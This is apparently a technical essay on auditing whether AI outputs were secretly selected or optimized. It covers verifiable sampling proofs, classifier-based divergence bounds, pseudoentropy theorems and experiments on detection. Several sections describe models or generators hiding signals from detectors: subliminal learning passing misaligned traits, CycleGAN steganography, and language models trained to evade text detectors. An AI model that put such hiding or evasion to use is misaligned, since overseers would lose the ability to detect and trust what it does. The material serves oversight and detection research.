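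A proof that a random-looking number is correct doesn't show that nobody selected it. *Verifiable Random Sampling* (Yeoh, Rethinasamy and colleagues, 2026) discusses *verifiable random functions*, keyed functions whose outputs anyone can check with a public key. Once the key is published, the function is fixed. Its owner can compute the outputs for many inputs in advance and, if he also controls the input, choose one that gives the output he wants.

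Customers of a commercial model usually have neither the weights nor the seed. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes cryptographic proofs that a reply followed a committed model and sampling rule, without revealing the weights or hidden instructions. By default, a provider can break the sampling rule on almost half of the tokens and still pass. Lowering that to a tenth would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. The proofs also don't cover small changes to the sampling, or a provider who tries many values of its own random input. They are meant to catch providers who save money by running a cheaper model, and they provide little evidence about selection.

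Even when no one can verify the seed, a user who can specify how replies begin can undo this kind of hidden selection without detecting it, using the same token-by-token method that removes any undetectable watermark. A company that controls its own sampler can do this more easily by supplying fresh random numbers that no other program has seen. Neither method removes a preference that training has built into the model's probabilities.

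### Training has no n

The most serious limitation is that developers mostly optimize models by training them, and gradient descent adjusts the weights directly, so there is no count of discarded outputs. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* compares reinforcement learning under a KL budget of $\Delta$ nats with best-of-$n$ at $n=e^\Delta$, so 10 nats would correspond to about 22,000 draws. But this comparison is about reward, and the best-of-$n$ cap on how much more likely any output can become doesn't carry over to trained models. A trained model can have a small average divergence from its base and still make one rare output a million times as likely.

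Someone with access to both models can impose a cap when the new model is used. Let the program draw $x$ from the trained model and release it with probability

$$\min\!\Big(1,\;\frac{M\,Q(x)}{P(x)}\Big),$$

and otherwise give no answer. The probability of releasing $x$ is then the smaller of $P(x)$ and $MQ(x)$, so no output is more than $M$ times as likely as under the base. With $M=1{,}000$, a harm with a base rate of one in a million stays below one in a thousand. Kalai and colleagues' *consensus sampling* also sometimes declines to answer. It combines several models and achieves a risk comparable to that of the safest among them, provided the safe models' outputs overlap enough.

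This works badly after heavy training. If a typical reply from the new model is 22,000 times as likely under that model as under the base, a program with $M=1{,}000$ would release fewer than one in twenty such replies.

### Trust in the records

A provider can also hide selection by falsifying its records, for example by drawing a thousand replies and logging only one. Rinberg and colleagues assume that nobody can alter the log unnoticed, that the attacker hasn't compromised the verification server, and that the choice of which replies to check is random and secret. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also need a period in which the server is known to be honest, to learn what normal mismatches look like.

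These assumptions are reasonable for a company that suspects one of its own servers, but much harder to justify for an outsider who suspects the company. Seeds from a public source would help, because trying other seeds would then be pointless, but the outsider would still need access to the weights or a practical way to prove what the model did. In *Seal, Then Sample*, one proved inference with a 70-billion-parameter model took about 14 hours.

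### The cost to useful optimization

The cap limits good outputs as much as bad ones. If the base model finds a correct proof once in a million attempts, choosing among 16 attempts cannot raise its success rate above 16 in a million. The cap also limits harmless changes. If the base model writes in a company's preferred style once in a hundred replies, a cap of 16 means that at most 16 percent of replies can use it.

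How much a cap on draws helps depends on the base model. If a harm has a base rate of one in a billion, a cap of 1,000 draws keeps the rate below one in a million. If the harm occurs once in a thousand replies, even best-of-16 could raise the rate to 1.6 percent. A strict cap makes most sense for a model that is already useful and thoroughly tested, and is a poor fit for a raw model that needs thousands of bits of change before anyone would want to use it.

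## How much divergence a trained classifier can certify

An auditor who has only outputs, and not the provider's records, weights or seeds, can train a classifier to separate samples from $P$ and $Q$ and use its results to compute a lower bound on the KL divergence. The bound is valid however he trains the classifier, but it can be close to zero even when the true divergence is thousands of bits.

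### A lower bound from any function

Let $f$ be any function that assigns a bounded number to each output. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, start from a formula of Donsker and Varadhan:

$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\sup_f\Big(\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\ln\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{f}\big]\Big).$$

To see why no function can give too high a value, use $f$ to reweight the base distribution, so that $Q_f(x)=Q(x)\,e^{f(x)}/\mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$. Then

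$$\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\ln\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^f\big]=D(P\,\|\,Q)-D(P\,\|\,Q_f).$$

The value falls short of the true divergence by $D(P\,\|\,Q_f)$, which is never negative. The shortfall is zero when $f$ is the log of $P/Q$, because the reweighted base $Q_f$ is then $P$.

Suppose a selector keeps only outputs from a set $E$ with base probability 1/1,024, which is 10 bits of selection. If $f$ is 10 on $E$ and zero elsewhere, the formula gives $10-\ln(1+(e^{10}-1)/1024)\approx 6.89$ nats, or 9.9 bits. Larger values of $f$ on $E$ bring the result closer to 10 bits.

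A trained classifier's logit is a natural choice of $f$, since the ideal classifier's logit is the log ratio. But the average logit over selected outputs can exceed the divergence unless the second term is subtracted. For example, if $P=Q$ and a badly trained classifier gives every output a logit of 3, the average is 3 nats although the divergence is zero. The second term is also 3, so the full formula correctly gives zero.

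A discriminator that answers only yes or no provides a bound too. If it labels a fraction $a$ of selected outputs and a fraction $b$ of base outputs "selected", the best function of its answer gives

$$a\ln\frac ab+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}.$$

For best-of-16, the best cutoff on the reward has $a=0.948$ and $b=0.169$, and certifies 1.49 of the 1.84 nats. Two discriminators with the same advantage can certify different amounts. One with $a=0.80$ and $b=0.02$ also has an advantage of 0.78, but it certifies 2.63 nats because it rarely labels base outputs "selected".

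### Restricting the class

A real classifier can compute only some functions. If $\mathcal F$ is the class it can compute, the most it can certify is

$$D_{\mathcal F}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big(\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\ln\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{f}\big]\Big).$$

*Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (2026) restricts distance in a similar way, using the difference between the averages of functions in a chosen class.

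The restricted divergence never exceeds the true one, and it can be far smaller. Suppose the functions in $\mathcal F$ take values between 0 and $B$, and no test that applies a cutoff to one of them has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. The average of $e^f$ under $P$ can then exceed its average under $Q$ by at most $(e^B-1)\varepsilon$, and it follows that

$$D_{\mathcal F}(P\,\|\,Q)\le(e^B-1)\,\varepsilon.$$

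With $B=20$ and $\varepsilon=2^{-64}$, the class can certify at most about $3\times10^{-11}$ nats. The true divergence could still be 128 bits, as it is for the generator with a 128-bit seed and a 256-bit output.

A low value therefore shows only that $P$ is close to $Q$ as far as $\mathcal F$ can measure, but a high value shows real distance if the auditor computes it on new data. A network could memorize which outputs in its training data were selected, assign 20 to those and zero to the rest, and appear to certify 20 nats on that data even if $P=Q$.

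A classifier can also pass every test in a class and still be far from ideal. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, describe a theorem of Trevisan, Tulsiani and Vadhan that applies to any function $g$ with values between 0 and 1, however complex. For every such $g$, there is a simple function $h$, built from about $1/\varepsilon^2$ tests in the class, such that no test in the class correlates with $g-h$ by more than $\varepsilon$. If $g$ is the ideal classifier for distinguishing selected outputs from base outputs, $h$ may be a much weaker classifier whose errors the tests can't detect.

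### When training misses a good test

A low value can also occur when the class contains an excellent discriminator that training doesn't find. Suppose the base produces 1,000 fair coin flips, and the selector keeps only strings with an even number of ones in ten secret positions. This is one bit of selection, and a very small network could check it. But there are about $2.6\times10^{23}$ ways to choose ten positions. A network that reads only nine of the right positions does no better than chance, so gradient descent has no partly correct answer to improve on. Solving linear equations, however, finds the positions easily from a little over a thousand selected strings.

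For a watermark with a fixed key, a good discriminator exists, but no efficient method can find it, because training would have to extract the key from samples. If the generator instead uses a fresh seed for every output, the discriminator class is too weak to contain a good discriminator.

Casacuberta and colleagues note that learning a predictor from labelled samples may be computationally hard even when the function to learn belongs to the class. They set this difficulty aside and count only the computation needed to evaluate the learned predictor. Many theorems about bounded tests also leave out the difficulty of learning, so an auditor can't tell from them whether his training run will succeed.

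An auditor can check the method by selecting outputs with a known rule and testing whether a trained classifier learns to detect the selection. If it doesn't, a low value on the real outputs is little evidence that they are close to the base distribution. If it does, that is only weak reassurance, because the real rule may be harder to learn than the known one.

### The log N ceiling

The number of samples limits the bound an auditor can certify, even with unlimited computing power. McAllester and Stratos consider any method that produces a lower bound on $D(P\,\|\,Q)$ from $N$ samples of $Q$ and is correct with probability at least $1-\delta$ for every pair of distributions. They prove that, even if the method knows $P$ exactly, its bound is at most $\ln N$ with probability at least $1-4\delta$.

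The proof compares $Q$ with a slightly different base,

$$\tilde Q=\Big(1-\frac1N\Big)Q+\frac1N\,P.$$

No output is more than $N$ times as likely under $P$ as under $\tilde Q$, so $D(P\,\|\,\tilde Q)$ is at most $\ln N$. But with probability at least 1/4, none of $N$ draws from $\tilde Q$ comes from the added $P$ part, and the sample then has the same distribution as a sample from $Q$. A method that too often returned a value above $\ln N$ on samples from $Q$ would therefore also do so on samples from $\tilde Q$, where that value would be wrong.

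With a million base outputs, a trained classifier can therefore certify at most 13.8 nats of divergence, or about 20 bits, and a billion outputs raise that limit to about 30 bits. Certifying the generator's 128 bits would take $2^{128}$ base outputs. Certifying the 1,870 bits in a 1,000-token reply with a single-pass watermark would take about $10^{563}$, even for an auditor who has the key.

Detecting selection takes far fewer samples than measuring it. Suppose an auditor finds a test that nearly every selected output passes and all 1,000 sampled base outputs fail. The auditor can be sure that the distributions differ, and 95 percent confident that fewer than about 3 in 1,000 base outputs would pass. That certifies about 8.4 bits of divergence, though the true amount might be 9 bits or 9,000.

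The same problem affects estimates of *mutual information*, such as the number of bits that an output reveals about a key. McAllester and Stratos prove that if a method is right at least 99 percent of the time on every distribution, then with probability at least 0.96 it certifies no more than $2\ln N+5$ nats from $N$ samples. For a million pairs of keys and outputs, that limit is about 47 bits.

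McAllester and Stratos's result contradicts a published theorem that a polynomial number of samples is enough for MINE, a method that trains a neural network to maximize the Donsker–Varadhan formula. They found that the theorem's proof applied a standard inequality to a bounded variable when it needed to bound the variable's exponential, which has a much larger range.

### Getting past the ceiling with the base model

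The ceiling doesn't apply if the auditor can compute the base probabilities $Q(x)$. He can train a second model $R$ on selected outputs and then compare the two models on new selected outputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\ln R(x)-\ln Q(x)\big]=D(P\,\|\,Q)-D(P\,\|\,R)\le D(P\,\|\,Q).$$

This is the Donsker–Varadhan formula with $f=\ln(R/Q)$. Its second term is zero because the probabilities in $R$ add up to 1, so the auditor needs no base samples to estimate it. To keep any single reply from contributing a large negative amount, he can mix some of $Q$ into $R$. Clipping large positive contributions at a limit fixed in advance only makes the bound more conservative.

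For language models, training $R$ is ordinary next-token training. Suppose that on new selected replies of 500 tokens, the base averages a loss of 1.40 nats per token and the retrained model averages 1.36. The difference is 20 nats per reply, or about 29 bits. An auditor with only samples of base replies would need about 485 million of them to certify that much divergence.

McAllester and Stratos propose a related estimate of mutual information, which trains models to estimate two entropies and subtracts one from the other. Each entropy estimate is too high on average, so their difference is not guaranteed to be an upper or a lower bound. An auditor who knows $Q$ has to estimate only the entropy of $P$, so the auditor's result is still guaranteed to be a bound.

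More computing power and better training can raise this bound, but not when cryptography hides the selection. The average of $\ln R(x)-\ln Q(x)$ is at most zero on base outputs. If it were noticeably positive on selected outputs, a bounded version of it would be an efficient test for telling the two apart, which the cryptography rules out.

### The Vadhan–Zheng theorem

Whatever the retrained model misses is $D(P\,\|\,R)$. A theorem of Vadhan and Zheng from 2012 explains when every efficient model must miss something. Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, restate it for two related random variables. $X$ is an input of $n$ bits, and $Y$ is a short output whose length is at most proportional to $\log n$. Up to negligible errors, these conditions are equivalent:

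- Every efficient randomized program $A$ that tries to produce $Y$ from $X$ leaves a divergence $D\big((X,Y)\,\|\,(X,A(X))\big)$ of at least $k$ bits.
- There is a $Z$ with at least $k$ more bits of entropy given $X$ than $Y$ has, such that no efficient test can tell $(X,Z)$ from $(X,Y)$.

The second condition means that $Y$ has *pseudoentropy*, a version of the false entropy in Goldreich's proof. For example, let $X=f(S)$ for a one-to-one one-way function $f$ and a random string $S$, and let $Y$ be one bit of information about $S$ that no efficient program can guess from $X$ noticeably better than chance. $X$ determines $Y$, so $Y$ has no entropy given $X$. But an efficient program trying to produce $Y$ from $X$ can do no noticeably better than flip a coin, which leaves a divergence of 1 bit from the true distribution. Efficient programs also can't noticeably distinguish the pair $(X,Y)$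 from $X$ paired with a fresh coin flip.

Partial predictability gives a number between zero and one. Suppose efficient programs can guess $Y$ correctly 90 percent of the time, but can't tell when they are wrong. The best program outputs its guess with probability 0.9 and the opposite bit otherwise. Its divergence from the truth is

$$0.9\log_2\frac1{0.9}+0.1\log_2\frac1{0.1}\approx0.47\text{ bits},$$

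and $Y$ looks like a bit with 0.47 bits of entropy.

A discriminator's task has this form, with $X$ an output and $Y$ its true label, "selected" or "base", in equal numbers. An efficient classifier that outputs probabilities is a program for producing $Y$, and its divergence from the truth is its excess loss, the amount by which its average log loss exceeds the ideal classifier's. By the theorem, the best efficient classifier's excess loss equals the extra randomness the labels appear to have. For a pseudorandom generator, the ideal loss is almost zero and the best efficient loss is almost 1 bit, so the labels look like coin flips to efficient classifiers.

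But a label contains at most 1 bit, so $k$ is about 1 whether the generator's output is 128 or a million bits from uniform. To measure larger amounts, let $X$ be the text so far and $Y$ the next token. If every efficient model's prediction stays 0.5 bits from the token's true distribution, the token appears to contain 0.5 bits more randomness than it does.

### What Hu and Vadhan add

In the original theorem, the distribution that looks most random and the best efficient imitation could differ. Hu and Vadhan show that, up to small errors and an increase in program size, one program provides both. Given $X$, it outputs a distribution for $Y$ that bounded tests can't distinguish from the real one, even when the tests also receive the program's probabilities. The same program works for several measures of randomness, including Shannon entropy and *min-entropy*, which depends on how often the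 best guess is right.

Their construction is also much cheaper for longer outputs. To fool tests of size $T$ with error $\varepsilon$ when $Y$ has $\ell$ bits, it needs a program of size

$$O\!\left(\frac{T\ell}{\varepsilon^2}+2^\ell\cdot\mathrm{poly}(1/\varepsilon,\ell)\right).$$

An earlier method, multicalibration, divides the inputs into groups in which the prediction is constant. For an $\ell$-bit output, the number of groups can grow like $(1/\varepsilon)^{2^\ell-1}$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, that is about ten million groups for a 3-bit output, ignoring constants, and a number with more than 130,000 digits for a 17-bit token. The $2^\ell$ in Hu and Vadhan's formula is only about 131,000 for such a token, and language models already compute about that many probabilities at every step. But for a whole reply of 1,000 tokens, $2^\ell$ would be $2^{17{,}000}$.

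Hu and Vadhan also prove a version for tests that can be found efficiently, whereas the original theorem also allows tests with arbitrary stored information. Given a procedure that searches for a distinguishing test, as an auditor's training run does, this version yields a simple model that the procedure can't distinguish from the real distribution. The model's remaining divergence is at most its extra entropy plus a small error. This version is the relevant one for a watermark with a fixed key, since no efficient search finds the tests that detect the watermark.

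### Why whole replies are different

The equivalence is false for long outputs. Agrawal, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Unifying computational entropies via Kullback-Leibler divergence*, use *relative pseudoentropy*, a computational form of relative entropy, for the smallest divergence that any efficient sampler can achieve. It is large for a one-way function $f$, because an efficient program that receives $f(S)$ can't produce a suitable $S$. The divergence of the program's output from the true distribution eventually exceeds any constant multiple of $\log n$. But $S$ doesn't look more random than it is, because an efficient test can compute $f$ on a proposed answer and check whether the result matches $f(S)$.

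This can make a next-token comparison much weaker than a discriminator. Suppose selected replies consist of $f(s)$ followed by a 256-bit string $s$, and base replies consist of $f(s)$ followed by an unrelated random string. If $f$ is one-to-one, the divergence is 256 bits. A discriminator that computes $f$ has an advantage of almost 1, but a model that writes from left to right can't predict the early bits of $s$. If the best method is to try all endings, a model that can make $2^{40}$ tries predicts only about the last 40 bits, so an auditor who compares losses would certify about 40 bits. If $s$ came before $f(s)$, a model that can compute $f$ would predict all of $f(s)$, and the auditor would certify all 256 bits.

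Agrawal and colleagues explain how to recover the equivalence by cutting a long output into short blocks. If the whole output is $\Delta$ bits from anything an efficient sampler can produce, then on average each of its $m$ blocks is at least $\Delta/m$ bits from any efficient prediction based on the blocks before it. The Vadhan–Zheng theorem applies to each block, and the apparent extra randomness across all the blocks adds up to at least $\Delta$ bits.

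The guarantee covers one replaced block at a time. A test that receives the real text up to some point can't distinguish the real next block from a more random substitute. It may still detect a text in which every block is a substitute, as the test that computes $f$ does. So a test of the finished reply might find a problem even if no efficient test can find one in the next token at any position.

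### How many samples an efficient test needs

An auditor usually has many outputs and can combine weak evidence from each. With unlimited computing power, the number he needs depends on the *Hellinger distance*,

$$d_H^2(P,Q)=\frac12\sum_x\Big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\Big)^2.$$

The best advantage on $k$ samples is between $1-e^{-k\,d_H^2}$ and $\sqrt{2k\,d_H^2}$, so about $1/d_H^2$ samples are both necessary and sufficient.

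If selection raises the share of replies that open with a question from 50 to 51 percent, the squared distance is about 0.00005, and reaching an advantage of one half takes between 2,500 and 13,900 replies. If instead 1 percent of selected replies contain a phrase that the base never uses, and the rest follow the base, 69 replies are enough to reach the same advantage. The best advantage on a single reply is 0.01 in both cases.

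In *Characterizing the Distinguishability of Product Distributions through Multicalibration*, Marcussen, Putterman and Vadhan define a version of this distance for efficient tests. Their *pseudo-Hellinger distance* $\delta$ is the smallest Hellinger distance between two distributions that circuits of size $s$ can't tell from $P$ and $Q$, respectively, with an advantage above $\varepsilon$. It leaves out differences that small circuits can't detect. Given $k$ samples, circuits of size $s$ can distinguish $P$ from $Q$ with an advantage of at most $\sqrt{2k\delta^2}+2k\varepsilon$, and somewhat larger circuits achieve at least $1-e^{-k\delta^2}-2k\varepsilon$. An efficient test therefore needs about $1/\delta^2$ samples.

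Suppose each base reply contains a random string, and each selected reply instead contains a fresh string from a secure pseudorandom generator. Selection also raises the share of replies that open with a question from 50 to 51 percent. The stand-in for $P$ can use truly random strings, so only the questions contribute to $\delta$. An efficient test therefore needs thousands of replies to distinguish selected replies from base replies, even though the divergence is more than 100 bits per reply.

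The theorem allows the "somewhat larger" circuits to have size $O(sk/\varepsilon^6)$ plus a polynomial in $k/\varepsilon$. For 100 samples and $\varepsilon=0.001$, the first term is about $10^{20}$ times $s$. Dwork and Tankala (2025), in *Supersimulators*, reduced the exponent from 6 to 2, which lowers the factor to about $10^8$. They also gave a version that uses the same circuit size for both bounds. It relies on *supersimulators*, which are efficient programs that imitate an arbitrarily complex function well enough to pass tests much larger than themselves. The circuit size in this version depends on the pair of distributions, and the guaranteed upper limit on that size includes the factor $k^{1/\varepsilon^2}$, which has about two million digits in the same example.

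In *Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability*, Dwork and Tankala (2025) study what efficient tests can detect from a few labelled samples. The samples are random strings, each labelled 0 or 1 by an unknown function. Any property of the function that a small circuit can test from a constant number of samples depends, approximately, only on the function's average value in each of a fixed number of groups, and a small circuit can sort the strings into those groups. An auditor who compares refusal rates across topics is using a test of this form.

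Steinberger and Zhang (2026), in *Products of Distinguisher Hulls*, track both rates, $a$ and $b$, instead of only their difference. They take the pairs of rates that circuits of a given size can achieve on one output, along with all weighted averages of those pairs, and combine this region with itself $n$ times. The combined region contains, up to an error of $\eta$ in each rate, every pair that circuits of size $s$ can achieve on $n$ outputs, provided the single-output circuits are larger than $s$ by a factor of about $n^2/\eta^2$. This factor is $10^8$ for 100 outputs and an error of 0.01. Conversely, larger joint circuits can approximately achieve every pair in the combined region.

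An auditor could in principle use these regions to work out how many outputs he needs for a required false-alarm rate. The results don't assume that anyone can sample from $P$ or $Q$ efficiently, but Steinberger and Zhang prove only that the circuits exist. Their constructions store well-chosen example outputs or earlier tests inside the circuit, and the proofs give no efficient way to find those examples or tests.

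## Whether optimization produces hidden selection without being built to

Cryptographers built every example of large hidden selection described so far. They proved that such selectors exist, but not that ordinary training would ever produce one. Chen and colleagues, for instance, constructed their constant-depth generator by hand.

### What an optimizer would need

To hide many bits of selection from every feasible test, an optimizer must select outputs by a rule the tester can't compute. The outputs also need enough entropy, because a selector can't keep one reply in a thousand if the model only gives three different replies. Finally, something has to reward the optimizer for escaping the test. Otherwise, optimization doesn't favor a hidden rule over a visible one that raises the score just as much.

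Entropy depends mostly on the task. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to identify which of eight models wrote a reply, then tested it on new kinds of prompts. The classifier was right for 95 percent of replies that argued a point or gave advice, but only 36 percent of replies that rewrote a given text. A task that leaves little freedom in wording limits both visible and hidden selection.

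When nothing rewards hiding, optimization can favor a watermark that outsiders can detect. Piet and colleagues ranked hundreds of watermark configurations by text quality and the number of tokens the key holder needs to find the mark. They did not score whether the mark escaped outsiders' tests. The winner for ordinary prose was a green-token scheme, which outsiders can also detect, even though the candidates included schemes that better preserve the model's distribution. At low sampling temperatures, the key holder needed a median of only 60 tokens to find the winning scheme's mark.

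### Optimizing a reward when nothing penalizes detection

Developers usually train language models to be helpful or correct, and don't penalize them for being detectable. A tester who can compute the reward can detect that it has risen. A tester who has the weights of both the original and the trained model can compute the ideal test, $\ln P(x)/Q(x)$, for any reply, so training can't hide a change in the reply distribution from that tester.

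An important exception is the many models that write out private reasoning before they reply. The probability of the reply alone is a sum over every possible reasoning text, which has far too many terms to compute. A tester who sees only the reply therefore can't compute the ideal test, though one who also sees the reasoning can treat it as part of the output.

The log ratio can also detect optimization in other models' text. In *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Text via Implicit Reward Model*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026) computed it with two small Llama models, one instruction-tuned and one not, and used it to separate human writing from the outputs of four larger systems, including GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. The *AUROC*, the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, was 97 percent, compared with 50 for guessing. Training by different developers apparently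 pushes text in similar directions.

A tester can't count on every reward model to do this, though. *ReMoDetect* (2024) found that a reward model scored the text of trained models above human writing, but two general-purpose reward models that Liu and colleagues tried had AUROCs of only 51 and 46 percent. These experiments also use human writing as the base, rather than the original model.

### How well classifiers separate trained models

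A tester without the weights has to learn the difference from text. For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues collected 11,000 replies from each of five chat systems to the same set of prompts. They fine-tuned a text-embedding model on 10,000 replies per system and tested it on the rest. It identified the right system 97.1 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for guessing.

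Differences between companies' models come partly from their original training data, so comparing a model with its own base is more relevant. Sun and colleagues' classifier separated the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B with 96.8 percent accuracy. If both kinds of error were equally common, the classifier's advantage was 0.936, which implies a divergence of at least about 4.6 bits by the yes-or-no formula. The true amount is probably much larger. Some of the accuracy may come from the choice of prompts, since in their other experiments Sun and colleagues gave base models web text to continue and gave tuned models conversational requests.

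In a more controlled test, Modarres and colleagues fine-tuned two models on mathematics problems with *LoRA*, which adds a small update to the weights, and then scaled the update from 5 percent to full strength. The stronger the update, the more accurately a classifier could separate the model's replies from the original's. Neighboring strengths were much harder to tell apart, and for Llama the accuracy stayed close to chance. Nearby settings probably produce nearly the same distribution, so the low accuracy isn't evidence of hiding.

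Both teams also rewrote the replies to find out which differences would survive:

| Text given to the classifier | Sun and colleagues, five chat systems | Sun and colleagues, four base models | Modarres and colleagues, eight model families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.1% | 87.3% | 81.4% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% | – |
| Paraphrased by another model | 91.4% | 71.7% | 71.9% |
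| Paraphrased, then stripped of formatting, punctuation, and some opening and closing words | – | – | 55.9% |
| Summarized | 58.1% | 44.7% | – |
| Chance | 20% | 25% | 12.5% |

Shuffling the words lowers the classifier's score by only about eight points on the chat systems, so much of the signal is in word choice. The classifier still does well after a full paraphrase changes the words, so the models must also differ in what they mention. Unlike a cryptographic watermark, these traces can be found without a key.

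A tester who can choose the prompts needs very little text to identify a model. *System Attribution in LLM Brand Recommendations* (2026) cites LLMmap, a tool that identified 42 model versions with over 95 percent accuracy using eight specially written prompts.

### Differences that classifiers miss

High accuracy shows that a classifier can detect part of the difference, but another part could remain hidden. Sun and colleagues, for example, compared sampling methods by generating replies from one Llama model in several ways, including ordinary random sampling and *greedy decoding*, which always outputs the most likely token. Their classifier told these two apart with only 59.6 percent accuracy, where guessing gives 50 percent.

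Greedy decoding wasn't designed to be hard to detect, but it is a severe form of selection because it leaves one possible reply per prompt. If the most likely token typically has a probability of 0.9, ordinary sampling produces a 300-token greedy reply with probability $0.9^{300}$, so the divergence is about 46 bits. A test that tells the two apart with 59.6 percent accuracy only proves a divergence of at least about 0.1 bits.

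The selection is hidden from a classifier that learns from text alone, but an efficient test can detect it. Anyone who has the model and suspects greedy decoding can run it on the same prompt and check whether the reply matches, apart from occasional differences due to rounding.

*Subliminal learning* is another undesigned effect of this kind. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a trait, such as a preference for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The version published in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that broadly misaligned behavior can pass to the student in the same way.

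A person who read the numbers would find nothing about owls in them. But an auditor can test for the effect by training one copy of the student on the suspicious numbers and another on ordinary numbers, then asking both for their favorite animal. The test requires many samples and the right starting model, but no secret key. According to Nature Asia, the effect depends on teacher and student being the same model, and the researchers don't yet understand the mechanism.

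Follow-up work makes cryptographic hiding look even less likely. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) found that gradients (the weight changes the data would cause in training) show promise for identifying the signal, but average internal activations did not. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes the effect to LoRA, so it may not be a general property of training on another model's outputs.

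So far, reward training appears to leave plenty of visible evidence, along with some differences that text classifiers miss but tests with more information detect. To test this further, researchers could measure a reward-trained model's divergence from the original using log-probabilities, then give strong classifiers many replies to the same prompts. If the divergence were large and every classifier failed, ordinary training could produce selection that no one without the weights could detect.

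### Training against a particular discriminator

In a generative adversarial network, the generator learns to produce outputs that a discriminator can't distinguish from real data. An early theoretical analysis found that a generator can come close to this by storing a random sample of realistic images and outputting one of them each time. On the order of $n\log n/\varepsilon^2$ images are enough to keep the advantage of a discriminator with $n$ adjustable weights below about $\varepsilon$. The generator can therefore pass this test almost perfectly while leaving out nearly every image it should be able to produce.

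Arora and Zhang (2017), in *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, checked whether real training ends up in this loophole. Their test uses the birthday paradox. In a group of only 23 people, two probably share a birthday, and in general a sample of about $\sqrt N$ items from $N$ equally likely ones has a good chance of containing a repeat. The test has four steps:

1. Generate $s$ images.
2. Let a program pick out the 20 most similar pairs.
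3. Look at those pairs and decide whether any are duplicates to the human eye.
4. Repeat with new batches. If batches of size $s$ often contain duplicates, the generator has only about $s^2$ different images.

They applied it to networks trained on more than 200,000 celebrity photographs. For a standard design called DCGAN, a batch of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, which implies that the network could produce roughly 160,000 different faces. For another design, ALI, duplicates were that frequent only in batches of 1,000, which implies about a million faces. The duplicated faces didn't closely match any training photograph, so the networks hadn't simply memorized their data.

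A million faces is still far fewer than the real distribution contains. If there were a trillion visibly different faces, all equally likely, a generator limited to 160,000 of them would be about 22.6 bits away. A test that judges one image at a time can't detect this repetition, and the discriminator missed it despite training on images throughout. Arora and Zhang found it with 400 samples and a person who looked at 20 pairs.

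The birthday test has limits. It also finds duplicates when one image is very common and the rest are varied, although that would be a fault too. It works poorly on blurry images because people can't decide which ones count as duplicates. On a network trained to produce images of bedrooms, it mostly found corrupted images with the same noise pattern. Arora and Zhang counted 43 of these in a batch of 900. A test of single images could have caught this defect.

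When Arora and Zhang increased only the discriminator's size, the number of different faces the generator produced grew roughly in proportion before leveling off. The generator seems to have stayed just varied enough to pass whichever discriminator it faced. *Do GANs learn the distribution?* (Arora, Risteski and Zhang, 2018) presents the test along with further theory. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), that theory shows that the loophole also exists in BiGANs, which have essentially the same architecture as ALI.

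A discriminator designed for a particular kind of generator can do better. *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs* (Bai 2018) shows that a GAN can in principle learn the true distribution from a polynomial number of samples if its discriminators are good at distinguishing the outputs of that class of generators. If local pseudorandom generators exist, no efficient discriminators can meet this condition for every class of small networks. But an auditor who knows roughly what kind of optimizer produced the outputs may be able to choose a suitable test.

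### Signals that training hid by itself

*CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (Chu and Zhmoginov, 2017) describes a network that hid information, unlike a generator that only leaves out faces. CycleGAN trains one network $F$ to turn images of one kind into another kind, and a second network $G$ to turn them back. Discriminators penalize unrealistic-looking outputs, and a further penalty applies if $G(F(x))$ differs from the original image $x$.

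Training produced an $F$ that encoded details of the original in a faint, high-frequency pattern, which $G$ used to reconstruct the original. The designers had hoped that $F$ would preserve the content visibly. The training objective rewarded both realism and reconstruction, the images had room for the pattern, and the discriminators didn't detect it. No one had planned the encoding, and it needed no cryptography to get past those discriminators. The pattern wasn't secure, since anyone with $G$ could read it.

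### Language models trained to evade a detector

*Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) reports a similar pattern for text. Training language models against the detector FastDetectGPT lowered its AUROC from 65 to 35 percent. A detector based on writing style, given 100 examples of the original model's text, scored 97 percent before this training and 96 percent after it. It also scored 96 percent after models were trained directly against it.

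An AUROC of 35 percent is worse than guessing, so FastDetectGPT tended to rate the trained models' text as more human than real human text. Someone who knew which detector the training had targeted could reverse its scores and get an AUROC of 65 percent, so the text was still distinguishable from human writing.

Rivera Soto and colleagues also built a stronger rewriting system that evaded all the detectors they tried when each saw a single document. As with the GANs, its output was easier to detect from several samples together, and detection improved as they averaged the detectors' scores over more documents. Five blog posts were enough to detect it, but on Reddit comments it remained hard to detect with up to 50.

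Optimizing against a particular discriminator therefore produces selection that the discriminator misses, even when nobody designs it. These experiments contain no example of selection that also escapes unrelated tests when enough samples are available. Gradient descent probably has trouble producing such selection, because a partly built pseudorandom function is usually easy to break and so earns little reward from a strong discriminator.

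There would be stronger evidence that optimization produces hidden selection without being built to if an optimizer trained against one family of detectors also defeated larger detectors, other kinds of detectors and tests on many samples, while its outputs stayed many bits from the base distribution. The evidence would be especially strong if this became more common as the training detectors grew stronger. In Arora and Zhang's experiment, stronger discriminators instead made the generator's outputs more varied.

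### Deliberate use of cryptography

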